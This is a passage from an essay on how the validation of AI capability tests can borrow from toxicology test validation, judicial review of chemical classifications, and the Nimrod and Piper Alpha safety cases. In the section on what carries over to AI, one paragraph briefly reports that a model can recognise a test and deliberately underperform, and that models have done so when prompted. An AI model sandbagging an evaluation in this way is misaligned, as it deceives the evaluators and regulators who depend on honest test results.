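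The solution was a *defined approach*, a fixed procedure for combining several sources of information (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022, *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*). The procedure leaves no room for expert judgment, so two people with the same data reach the same conclusion. The OECD adopted three defined approaches in June 2021 as Guideline 497, its first guideline of this kind. The simplest, called "two out of three", uses one test for each of the first three key events and takes the majority result. The other two add up points from two laboratory tests and a computer prediction, and differ only in the software used for the prediction.

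The two-out-of-three approach also has a rule for results near a threshold. Its protein-binding test is positive if the chemical uses up more than 6.38 percent of some protein fragments. But results between about 5 and 8.3 percent could easily fall on the other side of that threshold if someone repeated the test, so the OECD treats them as *borderline*. By default, the approach gives an answer only if at least two tests give the same clear result. This left 34 of 168 reference chemicals (20 percent) without an answer.

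The OECD also allows a stricter version for some purposes, in which a borderline positive counts as positive but a borderline negative counts as uncertain. This makes sense for a regulator who would rather restrict a harmless chemical than miss an allergen. An AI regulator could likewise treat scores just below a threshold as uncertain.

### When the reference test is wrong

If the mouse test is often wrong, validating a replacement by comparing its results with those of the mouse test will make a better test seem worse, because the two will disagree.

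Random error alone causes some of this. Suppose each mouse test gives the right answer with probability *q*, and errors in repeat tests are independent. Two tests agree if both are right or both are wrong, so a reproducibility of 77 percent means that

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.87$$

A perfect new test would agree with a single mouse result 87 percent of the time, and a new test exactly as good as the mouse test would agree 77 percent of the time. A regulator who demanded 90 percent agreement would probably reject both.

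Van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, go slightly further and argue that a new method shouldn't be expected to predict an animal test's result better than repeating the test would. On these assumptions, that is a little too generous to new methods, since a very good one could do better, but it is a sensible benchmark for a method that only has to match the mouse test.

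Systematic errors are harder to find. If a chemical makes mouse immune cells multiply but never causes allergies in people, the mouse test will give the same wrong result every time, and its reproducibility will look excellent. Only human data can reveal the error. Unusually, such data exist for skin allergies, because researchers have tested chemicals on volunteers' skin for decades. The OECD's experts collected 2,277 results from more than 1,700 publications, some from the 1950s.

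Even so, most of these studies had used a single dose, which was often too high or too low to settle the question. The experts could classify only 66 chemicals, 55 as sensitizers and 11 as non-sensitizers. The next table compares the methods, leaving out inconclusive results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Method | Balanced accuracy against mouse data | Sensitivity against human data | Specificity against human data | Balanced accuracy against human data |
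|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | – | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| Two out of three | 84% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Points, first software | 81% | 93% | 44% | 69% |
| Points, second software | 80% | 94% | 44% | 69% |

The mouse test catches nearly all the sensitizers but also flags most of the harmless chemicals. Its percentages correspond to 44 of 47 sensitizers flagged and 2 of 9 harmless chemicals cleared. It therefore classified 46 of the 56 chemicals correctly, or 82 percent, while calling every chemical a sensitizer would have been correct for 47.

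The mouse test flagged 51 of the 56 (44 correctly) and cleared 5 (2 correctly). If a regulator treated these results as the truth, a new method that was right about all 56 would have a sensitivity of 44 out of 51, or 86 percent, and a specificity of 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 63 percent, and the regulator would have good reason, by its own standard, to reject it.

The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. Across all the chemicals, including borderline ones, one of the computer programs has a balanced accuracy of 81 percent against mouse data, and the protein-binding test has 78 percent. Against human data, the program falls to 69 percent and the protein-binding test rises to 82 percent. A likely reason is that programs like this one learned partly from mouse results, so they reproduce the mouse test's mistakes. AI evaluators run the same risk when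 they validate a new benchmark by its correlation with an old one, or an automated grader by its agreement with another model.

The fat-soluble chemicals show how hard it can be to tell which test is wrong. The laboratory tests missed more of the mouse test's positives among these chemicals than among others. Danish experts suspected that the chemicals hardly dissolved in the watery test medium and so never reached the cells, but most of the missed chemicals had killed cells in at least one of the tests. The human data suggested that most of the mouse test's false alarms involve the same kind of chemical, in which case some of the laboratory tests' apparent misses were correct results. Only 12 of these chemicals have usable human data, and the OECD doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

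The small number of chemicals weakens the comparison. The mouse test cleared 2 of 9 harmless chemicals, so its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. Van der Zalm and colleagues cite an earlier study with more chemicals, in which the mouse test classified 74 percent correctly and various defined approaches classified 76 to 85 percent correctly. In the data behind that study, the mouse test cleared half of the harmless chemicals. The two-out-of-three approach also scores higher in the table because it gives no result for hard cases. When it has to classify every chemical, its balanced accuracy against human data drops from 88 to 83 percent. It still seems clearly better than the mouse test at clearing harmless chemicals, but the estimated size of the gap is unreliable.

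### From "validated" to "valid for what"

ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (March 2024) retired the committee's 1997 criteria and called one-size-fits-all validation outdated. It argues that completing a fixed process does not permanently establish confidence in a method, and that developers should start with the *context of use*, a statement of exactly how the method will be used and for what regulatory purpose. The Food and Drug Administration uses the same term in its framework for judging whether AI models in drug applications are credible.

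How much evidence a test needs depends on how its results will be used. A company deciding which of a thousand chemicals to study first can use a fairly rough test, but a regulator deciding whether to declare a chemical safe needs a better one. Similarly, the 40 hacking exercises might be good enough for picking models to examine more closely but not for exempting a model from security duties. ICCVAM also warns that a method may be acceptable to one agency but not another, or even to only some offices within an agency, because they work under different laws.

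Van der Zalm and colleagues, who include staff of regulators and of the PETA Science Consortium, an animal-protection group, had already proposed five elements that ICCVAM adapted. They fit AI tests without much strain:

| Element | For a toxicity test | For the invented hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | The result answers the regulator's question with tolerable uncertainty. | The score helps decide whether a model needs the security duties. |
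| Human biological relevance | The test resembles the relevant human biology. | The exercises resemble the networks that attackers would face. |
| Technical characterization | The test is reproducible and has known limits. | Other evaluators get the same score from the same model and tools. |
| Data integrity and transparency | The raw data are sound, and the method is as public as possible. | Reviewers can inspect a record of every attempt. |
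| Independent review | People without a conflict of interest check the evidence. | People with no stake in the developer do the same. |

The second element lets a developer argue from human biology when the animal test is a poor standard. Van der Zalm and colleagues give the example of the rabbit eye test for irritating chemicals, which dates from 1944 and became an OECD guideline in 1981 without formal validation. Old tests were in effect exempt from the standard their replacements had to meet. A later review compared rabbit and human eyes and concluded that nobody should use the rabbit test to judge new methods.

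The danger of this flexibility is that a developer can validate a test for a modest purpose and other people can then use it for a more ambitious one. ICCVAM's report consists of recommendations, so it can't prevent that by itself. A rule for AI scores would have to forbid using a score outside the context its validity argument covers.

### Time and money

Nearly everyone involved thinks validation takes too long. ICCVAM describes the old process as flexible in principle but slow and expensive in practice, and van der Zalm and colleagues complain that it has become more rigid than intended in Guidance Document 34. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000. Harrill works at the US Environmental Protection Agency and helps lead the revision of the guidance.

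The time varies a lot:

- A newer version of the protein-binding test needed about three years from ring trial to adoption.
- A skin-cell test finished its ring trial in under a year, in early 2010, but the OECD adopted it only in 2015.
- A test on fish gill cells needed less than two years of laboratory work, which ended in 2016, and became a guideline in 2021.
- The defined approaches for skin allergies took about three and a half years, from a special session in December 2017 to adoption in June 2021, although the laboratory tests in them already had guidelines.

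Van der Zalm and colleagues would drop the full ring trial in some cases, such as when only one laboratory will ever run the test. They also suspect that a ring trial may measure the skill of the laboratories more than the quality of the method. Other toxicologists reply that regulators can't trust a method that nobody has made work outside its inventor's laboratory. Ring trials have revealed unexpected faults, such as differences between plastic dishes that one company sold in different regions. The examples above somewhat support these toxicologists, because most of the delay for the skin-cell and gill-cell tests came after the ring trial. But those examples are all successes, and a failure can be much more expensive.

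Harrill describes a validation study of a test that used breast-cancer cells to detect chemicals that imitate estrogen. ICCVAM received the nomination for the test in 2004. The study ended in 2011, after costing more than $4 million, because a fairly minor difference in procedure had prevented the laboratories from reproducing each other's results. The study served its purpose by keeping an unreliable test out of regulation, but a cheap preliminary check between two laboratories might have found the problem years earlier.

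Such checks are central to the OECD's revision of Guidance Document 34, which began in 2023. The experts are writing *readiness criteria*, a list of questions about a method's purpose, protocol, data and reproducibility that a developer should be able to answer before anyone pays for a large study. In September 2025 the 2005 text was still current, and the experts had draft templates for laboratory and computer methods. Harrill also reports more ordinary causes of delay: staff leave, equipment breaks down, funding runs out and chemicals get stuck at borders.

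### What carries over to AI models

The OECD's Guidance Document 34 notes that its principles, though written for biology-based tests, "may be applicable to other Test Methods". Several of these principles would suit tests of AI models.

The most useful lesson from toxicity testing is probably to validate the method separately from the result. Experts could validate a hacking test once, before anyone knew which models would pass, and each developer would then only have to show that its model fits the conditions for using the test. If experts had to validate the test again for each new model, the model would be obsolete before they finished. Half a million dollars for validation is very little next to the cost of training a leading model, and it would be spread across many models. A system like Mutual Acceptance of Data could also let a developer run a test once for several governments, each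 of which would still choose its own threshold and duties. That would require something like Good Laboratory Practice, since companies would be testing their own products.

Other parts depend on chemicals staying the same. The OECD could use patch tests from the 1950s because a pure chemical has the same properties today as it had then. An AI model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and any further training, and its developer can change all of these after the test. Evidence about a reference model from two years ago may be of little use for judging a new one that works differently. Toxicologists can also publish their lists of reference chemicals without spoiling the test, whereas a published set of hacking exercises may end up in the next model's training data.

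Chemicals also don't react to being tested. In a ring trial, codes keep the laboratory staff from knowing which chemical they have. An AI evaluator also has to consider whether the model can recognize the test, because a model that does could deliberately do badly. Models have already done so when researchers prompted them to. If the model behaved the same way in five laboratories, repeating the test in all of them would not reveal the problem, and the error would be as reproducible as a mouse's reaction to a harmless chemical.

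Disagreement between laboratories also means something different in AI evaluation than in toxicity testing. If two laboratories disagree about whether a chemical is a sensitizer, the protocol probably needs tightening. But if one team gets a model to solve 31 of 40 exercises and another gets it to solve only 12, a tighter protocol could hide the more important fact that the model can solve 31. Evaluators need a fixed protocol to compare models, but for a rule-out claim they should also let skilled teams depart from it, and should use the highest score that passes checks.

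AI evaluators also lack the understanding of mechanisms that made the defined approaches possible. ICCVAM warns that a test based only on a correlation may be hard to extend to kinds of chemicals outside the validation study. Toxicologists know roughly how a chemical causes an allergy and can test the steps separately. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model's skill at exercises leads to a successful attack, so a correlation among older models is weak evidence about a new kind of model.

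Toxicologists and AI evaluators also lack opposite kinds of reference cases. Toxicologists had plenty of sensitizers but only 11 chemicals that they could call harmless to people, so their estimates of specificity are poor. AI evaluators have many weak models but, as in the virology example, hardly any known to have a dangerous capability, so their estimates of sensitivity are poor.

A regulator could copy the approach of the guideline that disregards negative results for fat-soluble chemicals. The rules for an AI test could list conditions under which a low score doesn't count, such as missing tools, too little time or signs that the model recognized the test. A high score under the same conditions would still count, as long as the model got it by solving the exercises.

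## Courts reviewing classifications based on models and tests

If a regulator imposed security duties on the developer whose model solved 31 of 40 hacking exercises, the developer might sue. The judges would probably know little about hacking, and they wouldn't run the test again. They would mostly ask whether the regulator had considered the relevant evidence and explained how it got from the score to the duties. Judges have already asked this about regulators' classifications of chemicals, which also rely on imperfect models and tests, and the regulator lost in two of these cases, one American and one European.

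### A gas model for a solid

Methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI) is an ingredient of the polyurethane foams in furniture and insulation. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed it as a "high-risk" air pollutant, which made one of the agency's programs less attractive to factories that used it. Under the program, a factory that cut its hazardous emissions by 90 percent ahead of schedule could postpone stricter rules for six years. If it fell short on one pollutant, it could compensate with extra cuts in another, but extra cuts in ordinary pollutants counted for only a tenth of their amount when the shortfall was in a high-risk one.

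The EPA had 189 pollutants to sort, so it used a shortcut. A mathematical model of how gas spreads through air gave the concentration near a typical factory that emits ten tons a year. This was 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter for every pollutant, because the model ignored the differences between them. The EPA compared it with each pollutant's *reference concentration*, the most that a person could breathe for 70 years without any ill effect, as estimated from animal studies. A pollutant was high-risk if the first number was at least 10 times the second. For MDI, the ratio was

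$$\frac{5.02}{0.05} \approx 100$$

MDI was therefore far above the threshold. A trade association challenged its listing, and in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the listing because both numbers were flawed.

The 5.02 came from a model that assumed a gas at 20°C leaving a single ten-meter chimney. MDI is a solid at that temperature, hardly evaporates, and usually spreads as fine particles. When the association pointed this out, the EPA replied that factories probably emit MDI at higher temperatures, where it would behave like a gas. The EPA had no evidence for this, and its own records showed that MDI is still solid at 37°C. The judges found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical.

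The judges did not object to simple models. Congress had asked for a list of pollutants that "may" pose high risks, so the EPA could use a model that flagged too many, and it didn't have to defend the model again for every chemical. The association argued that the model fit MDI poorly because MDI leaks from many places in a factory rather than from one chimney. The EPA conceded that its model overstates concentrations in such cases, but the association lost this argument because it had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect. The EPA lost on MDI's other properties because the association had specific evidence about them and the EPA had no real answer.

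The agency had also removed a safeguard from its draft rule, a "reality check" under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small factories don't report their emissions. The association had data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI, but the agency dismissed them as irrelevant. The judges warned that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely they will examine its response to evidence that the model fits poorly.

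The 0.05 came from a study in which rats that inhaled MDI developed irritated noses. The EPA had said it was looking for serious effects, such as cancer, birth defects and death, but its lawyer admitted that nobody had checked whether the effects behind the reference concentrations were serious. In Kane's terms, using the gas model was a failure of extrapolation and relying on nasal irritation in rats was a failure of the decision link, and a ratio ten times the threshold couldn't make up for either.

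In a later case about hazardous waste, the same court (D.C. Circuit, 2000) held by two votes to one that another EPA test, this one for toxicity, was valid for some wastes but not for others. This is close to the toxicologists' idea that a test is valid only for a particular context of use.

### The density of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The EU's expert Committee for Risk Assessment preferred the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen. The European Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders with enough fine particles, and manufacturers and their customers sued.

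The classification relied mainly on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which animals that inhaled the dust developed lung tumors. Such a result means little if the animals inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, because many kinds of dust might then cause tumors. The committee therefore had to check how much space the dust took up in the lungs. This volume is the mass of the dust divided by its density:

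$$V = \frac{m}{\rho}$$

The committee used the density of single particles. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump, and the clumps are less dense, so the same mass takes up more room. With invented numbers, 8 milligrams of dust would fill 2 cubic millimeters at a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimeter, but 5 cubic millimeters at a density of 1.6. If the lungs stop clearing dust properly at 3 cubic millimeters, the study is usable only if the first density is right.

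In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), gives two reasons. First, the committee had ignored the clumping, which made its conclusion about the lungs implausible, and the Commission had made the same "manifest error" by following the committee. Second, the law covers only substances with an *intrinsic* property of causing cancer, and the General Court thought this hazard came from the form and amount of the dust. The General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) quotes a note in the Commission's own regulation that describes the hazard in similar terms, as arising when people inhale enough dust to seriously impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

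A similar dispute could easily arise over an AI model that can break into networks only when someone connects it to specialized hacking software. A law that imposes duties on "models with dangerous capabilities" should specify whether it covers such a model.

France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*, Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended reversing the annulment. The Court of Justice upheld it in August 2025, but on narrower grounds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. But it agreed with the General Court that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The Court of Justice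 did not rule on intrinsic properties.

EU judges may fault a regulator for ignoring the clumping, but not for considering it and then choosing a density they dislike. This distinction is hard to draw, because recognizing that clumping is relevant takes some scientific knowledge. But it is useful to regulators, since the classification would have had a much better chance if the committee had discussed the clumping and given a scientific reason for its choice. The Court of Justice also accepted that a single study can be decisive, so a designation based on one benchmark isn't necessarily unlawful.

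The case was so slow that the transition period for the new labels ended in October 2021, almost four years before the final ruling (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). That delay is long enough for most AI models to become obsolete.

### What American judges expect from an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but repealed the requirement after learning that most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary,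 partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags.

*State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to a difference of expert opinion.

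This standard is lenient. The judges in the MDI case said that few rules fail it. In another case from 1983, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are surely at those frontiers.

Courts defer less to agencies on what the law means. The judges in the MDI case accepted the EPA's reading of "high risk" under *Chevron*, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If Congress imposed duties on models with "dangerous cyber capabilities", judges would now decide for themselves what that phrase means, though they would still give the agency leeway in finding that a model has those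 capabilities. The agency could therefore lose even with good evidence that its test measures a construct, because the court could find that the statute refers to a different one.

Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it later with a better argument. An employer like Albemarle could at least commission a validation study shortly before trial, but a regulator needs its validity argument before it announces the designation.

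### Reasons and precaution in Europe

EU institutions have a treaty obligation to give reasons for their legal acts. *Pfizer* (2002) is the best-known case on how this obligation applies when the science is uncertain. In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The EU feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people.

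The evidence was incomplete. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. It wanted figures on how much resistance spread from livestock before anyone made a full risk assessment. According to a court announcement reprinted by Times Higher Education, Pfizer and Alpharma, which made another of the antibiotics, complained that the institutions were pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. Pfizer also claimed that the EU had breached its duty to give reasons. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from UNEP (2002), the UN's environment program.

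*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) sets out the rules the court applied. The institutions can act without conclusive proof of a risk, but not on "mere conjecture". They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the data allow, normally from independent experts. They may reject the experts' conclusion only for specific reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the experts' opinion. Politicians must decide how much risk society should accept, because the experts have no democratic mandate.

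Under these rules, a regulator could impose duties even if its test had a weak extrapolation link. It wouldn't need proof that the hacking exercises predict real attacks, but it would need competent people to have assessed the question and found some evidence that they do, rather than just asserting that high scores are worrying.

Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, thinks courts should read the duty to give reasons as a duty to lay out the whole chain of reasoning, from the most basic assumptions to the conclusion. This is nearly Kane's interpretation/use argument. On his reading of *Pfizer*, the judges checked whether the institutions' reasoning was valid in the logician's sense, meaning that its conclusion followed from its premises, but not whether it was sound, which also requires the premises to be true.

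This division of labor lets judges review a scientific decision without claiming scientific expertise. But if Kane is right that doubtful assumptions are more common than faulty logic, judges who check only the logic will miss most of the problems. The judges in the MDI and titanium dioxide cases did find bad assumptions, but only with the help of opponents who knew the chemistry.

### Why *Daubert* is a different question

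Lawyers who hear about an unreliable scientific test often think of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony out of court. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. *Daubert* suggested some questions for judges to ask, which translate easily to benchmarks:

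| *Daubert* question | What a judge could ask about the hacking exercises |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? | Do models with higher scores do better against realistic networks? |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Has anyone outside the developer examined the exercises and the grading script? |
| What is its error rate? | How often does the test flag a model without the skill, or clear a model with it? |
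| Do standards control how people use it? | Do all evaluators allow the same tools, time and number of attempts? |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | Do independent evaluators use it to judge danger, or only to rank models? |

The question about error rates would embarrass most benchmarks, since few of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed estimated even their sampling error.

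*Daubert* also requires the testimony to fit the dispute. The Supreme Court gave the example of an expert on the phases of the moon, who could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone was more likely to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, a high benchmark score could be no evidence that the model caused a particular break-in.

*Daubert* doesn't govern an agency that writes a rule or designates a model. An agency doesn't have to use a test that experts generally accept, and there may not be one for a new danger. *Daubert* would apply if the victims of a cyberattack sued an AI developer in federal court and their expert relied on a benchmark score. The judge might well exclude a score that an agency could lawfully have used for a precautionary rule, because the victims have to prove that the model caused their loss, while the agency may only have to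 show a reasonable basis for preventing future losses.

### Designating a model on one score

Suppose an American law lets an agency impose security duties on any AI model that "may enable serious attacks on computer networks". The agency designates the model that solved 31 of 40 exercises, and the only reason it gives in its order is that 77.5 percent is above the threshold of 70. The developer objects that it ran the model against ten replicas of company networks with working defenses, and the model failed to get into any of them. The agency replies that it still considers the exercises a suitable measure.

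A court would probably set this designation aside. The EPA gave much the same reply about MDI, saying it "still believes" its model was appropriate. The agency would also have to explain why retrieving a file from a small simulated network amounts to a *serious* attack, as the EPA had to explain why a sore nose is a high risk. An EU court would ask whether the regulator had considered real networks' defenses, but it wouldn't decide how much those defenses matter.

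The developer has to bring evidence about its own model. If it argued only that benchmarks are unrealistic in general, it would probably lose, as the trade association did when it couldn't show that MDI leaks more than other chemicals.

Now suppose the agency had published a validity argument before designating any model. In it, the agency claims only that models above the threshold can break into the networks of small organizations with weak defenses, such as rural clinics, and explains why such attacks are serious. It describes a study of eight earlier models, in which the five above the threshold broke into at least some replicas of such networks and the three below it broke into none. The agency admits that a model may score above the threshold by luck, and explains that it would rather designate a few harmless models than miss a dangerous one. It also lets developers contest a designation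 with evidence about their own models, as the EU AI Act lets providers do.

The developer submits its ten failed attacks. This time the agency has a real answer. The replicas had stronger defenses than the networks in its claim. And even for well-defended networks, ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

at the usual 95 percent confidence. A criminal can try thousands of networks automatically, and a success rate of only 1 percent would give about ten break-ins per thousand attempts.

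The court would probably uphold this designation, even if the judges found the developer's experts slightly more convincing. They would only have to find that the agency had considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, not that the model is dangerous. A study of eight models is weak support for a general rule, and this model might be harmless. Surviving judicial review is therefore poor evidence that a test is valid, although failing review because the agency had no answer to specific evidence is a fairly good sign that the test is flawed.

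### Whether a written argument makes a regulator safer

A regulator's lawyers might still advise it to write as little as possible, because a challenger can attack every assumption in a validity argument. The two chemical cases partly support this advice. The titanium dioxide committee wrote out a calculation, and the companies found the one number in it that got the classification overturned. The EPA lost its second point partly because it had announced that only serious health effects counted, and a vaguer announcement would have been harder to use against it.

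Paskalev gives another example, a genetically modified potato that the EU authorized for cultivation. The European Food Safety Authority had reasoned that the potato was very unlikely to spread resistance to certain antibiotics, and that these antibiotics weren't important in medicine. Then the World Health Organization listed them as very important. The authority kept its conclusion and announced that either reason was enough on its own. This badly damaged its credibility, and five countries challenged the authorization in court. The authority would have had more freedom to respond if it had never explained its reasoning.

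But saying nothing is not safe either, because a court can annul a decision for lack of explanation. If the titanium dioxide committee had left out its calculation, the companies would have asked why it hadn't checked for overloaded lungs. The EPA could have avoided its second defeat by reading the studies behind its own numbers. In both cases, a reviewer who asked about each assumption might have found the fault before the opponents did. It is also good for the public that the authority found it embarrassing to change its reasoning about the potato.

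A written argument probably helps a regulator that has good evidence and hurts one that doesn't, as a validity requirement should. The exception is a regulator that is right about the model but claims more than it needs to. If the agency in the hacking example had written that high-scoring models can break into "any company", the ten failures would have been a serious problem.

A regulator can also protect its decision by giving independent grounds for it. The judges in the MDI case saw no point in sending the decision back to the EPA, because the agency had not suggested any other basis for the listing. An agency that relied on both the exercises and a separate trial by professional hackers, and stated that either would be sufficient, might keep its designation if a court rejected one of them. It would have to hold that view from the start, unlike the food authority, which came to it only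 under pressure.

Companies or their trade associations brought the MDI, titanium dioxide and *Pfizer* cases, all seeking less regulation. An AI regulator that expects most of its lawsuits to come from developers has good reason to argue carefully when it imposes duties, but much less reason when it accepts a rule-out claim. Environmental groups do sue American agencies for regulating too little, but they usually need an official decision to challenge. If a developer can exempt itself based on its own low score, there may be no such decision. A law could require the regulator to publish a reasoned decision every time it accepts a rule-out claim, and give someone other than the developer the right to contest it.

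## Safety cases and the Nimrod accident

In several dangerous industries, a company can't operate a plant until a regulator accepts its written argument, called a safety case, that the plant is safe enough. Courts, by contrast, usually examine a regulator's reasoning after the decision. Some of the ways safety cases have failed would be easy to repeat with AI.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

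On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, the fire burst the pipelines from neighboring platforms, and 167 people died. Smoke reached many of them in the living quarters, where they were waiting for helicopters that couldn't land.

The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster, but *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (Cullen, 1990) found their inspections too superficial to be much of a test of the platform's safety. Cullen recommended that every operator show the regulator that it had identified the major hazards, controlled them, and given the crew a refuge and a way to escape. Nuclear plants and large chemical works already had similar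 duties. Regulations of 1992 made it illegal to run an offshore installation without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive had accepted, and existing installations had until November 1995 to get one.

For a new platform, this rule imposes a halt, the strictest default for a missing argument. Operators of existing platforms could accept the rule because they had a few years to prepare and their hazards, mostly fire and gas, were familiar.

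A safety case starts with a main claim, which the author divides into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Suppose an operator claims that a fire won't kill anyone who reaches the refuge. The sub-claims are that the walls keep smoke out for an hour and that everyone can leave within that hour. The operator supports the first with a fire test and the second with drills in which the crew left in 40 minutes. The operator must also explain why this evidence is good enough. The drills raise a problem of extrapolation, in Kane's terms, because a drill on a calm afternoon is a poor guide to a night when fire blocks half the lifeboats.

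The evidence in a safety case can vary widely in quality. A British Ministry of Defence procedure, MOD (2007), allows factual, historical, analytical, test and "judgmental" information, so a reader has to check which sub-claims depend on a measurement and which on someone's opinion. Many safety cases present the argument as a diagram of linked boxes, which makes a missing link easier to spot but can make a weak argument look rigorous.

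### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The aircraft had a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. Three organizations worked on it between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, identified and assessed the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team managed the work and dealt with the hazards BAE had not resolved. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent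 adviser.

BAE had listed the fatal hazard as number H73. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had not assessed it properly and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It had left 40 percent of all the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation of further work. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

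Either of the other organizations could have found this out by reading BAE's reports, but the Ministry's team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The Ministry's team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

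Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and blamed the failure partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak statistical evidence. By the calculation used for the ten failed hacking attempts, 30 years without a certain kind of fire is compatible with a yearly probability of up to 9.5 percent. The relevant record was also shorter. He found that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling, and BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refueling equipment only in about 1989. Fifteen years without a fire would be compatible with a yearly probability of up to 18 percent. People who believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to do such a calculation, and writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

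*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes military safety cases in general as too long, obscure and expensive. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew it had a safety case, although the crews and mechanics there understood the aircraft's condition best.

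Many of these complaints were old. Cullen, the judge who brought safety cases to offshore oil, had heard similar ones when he investigated the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed services to write shorter ones themselves, with help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary announced a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new name doesn't seem to have caught on, since the authority's manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue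 3*, still refers to "Air System Safety Cases". But the manual's chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as its main example.

His advice about who should write a safety case is only partly useful for AI. A developer that writes its own has the knowledge that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case lacked, but it also has a product to sell, so someone else has to challenge what it writes.

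### Leveson's objection

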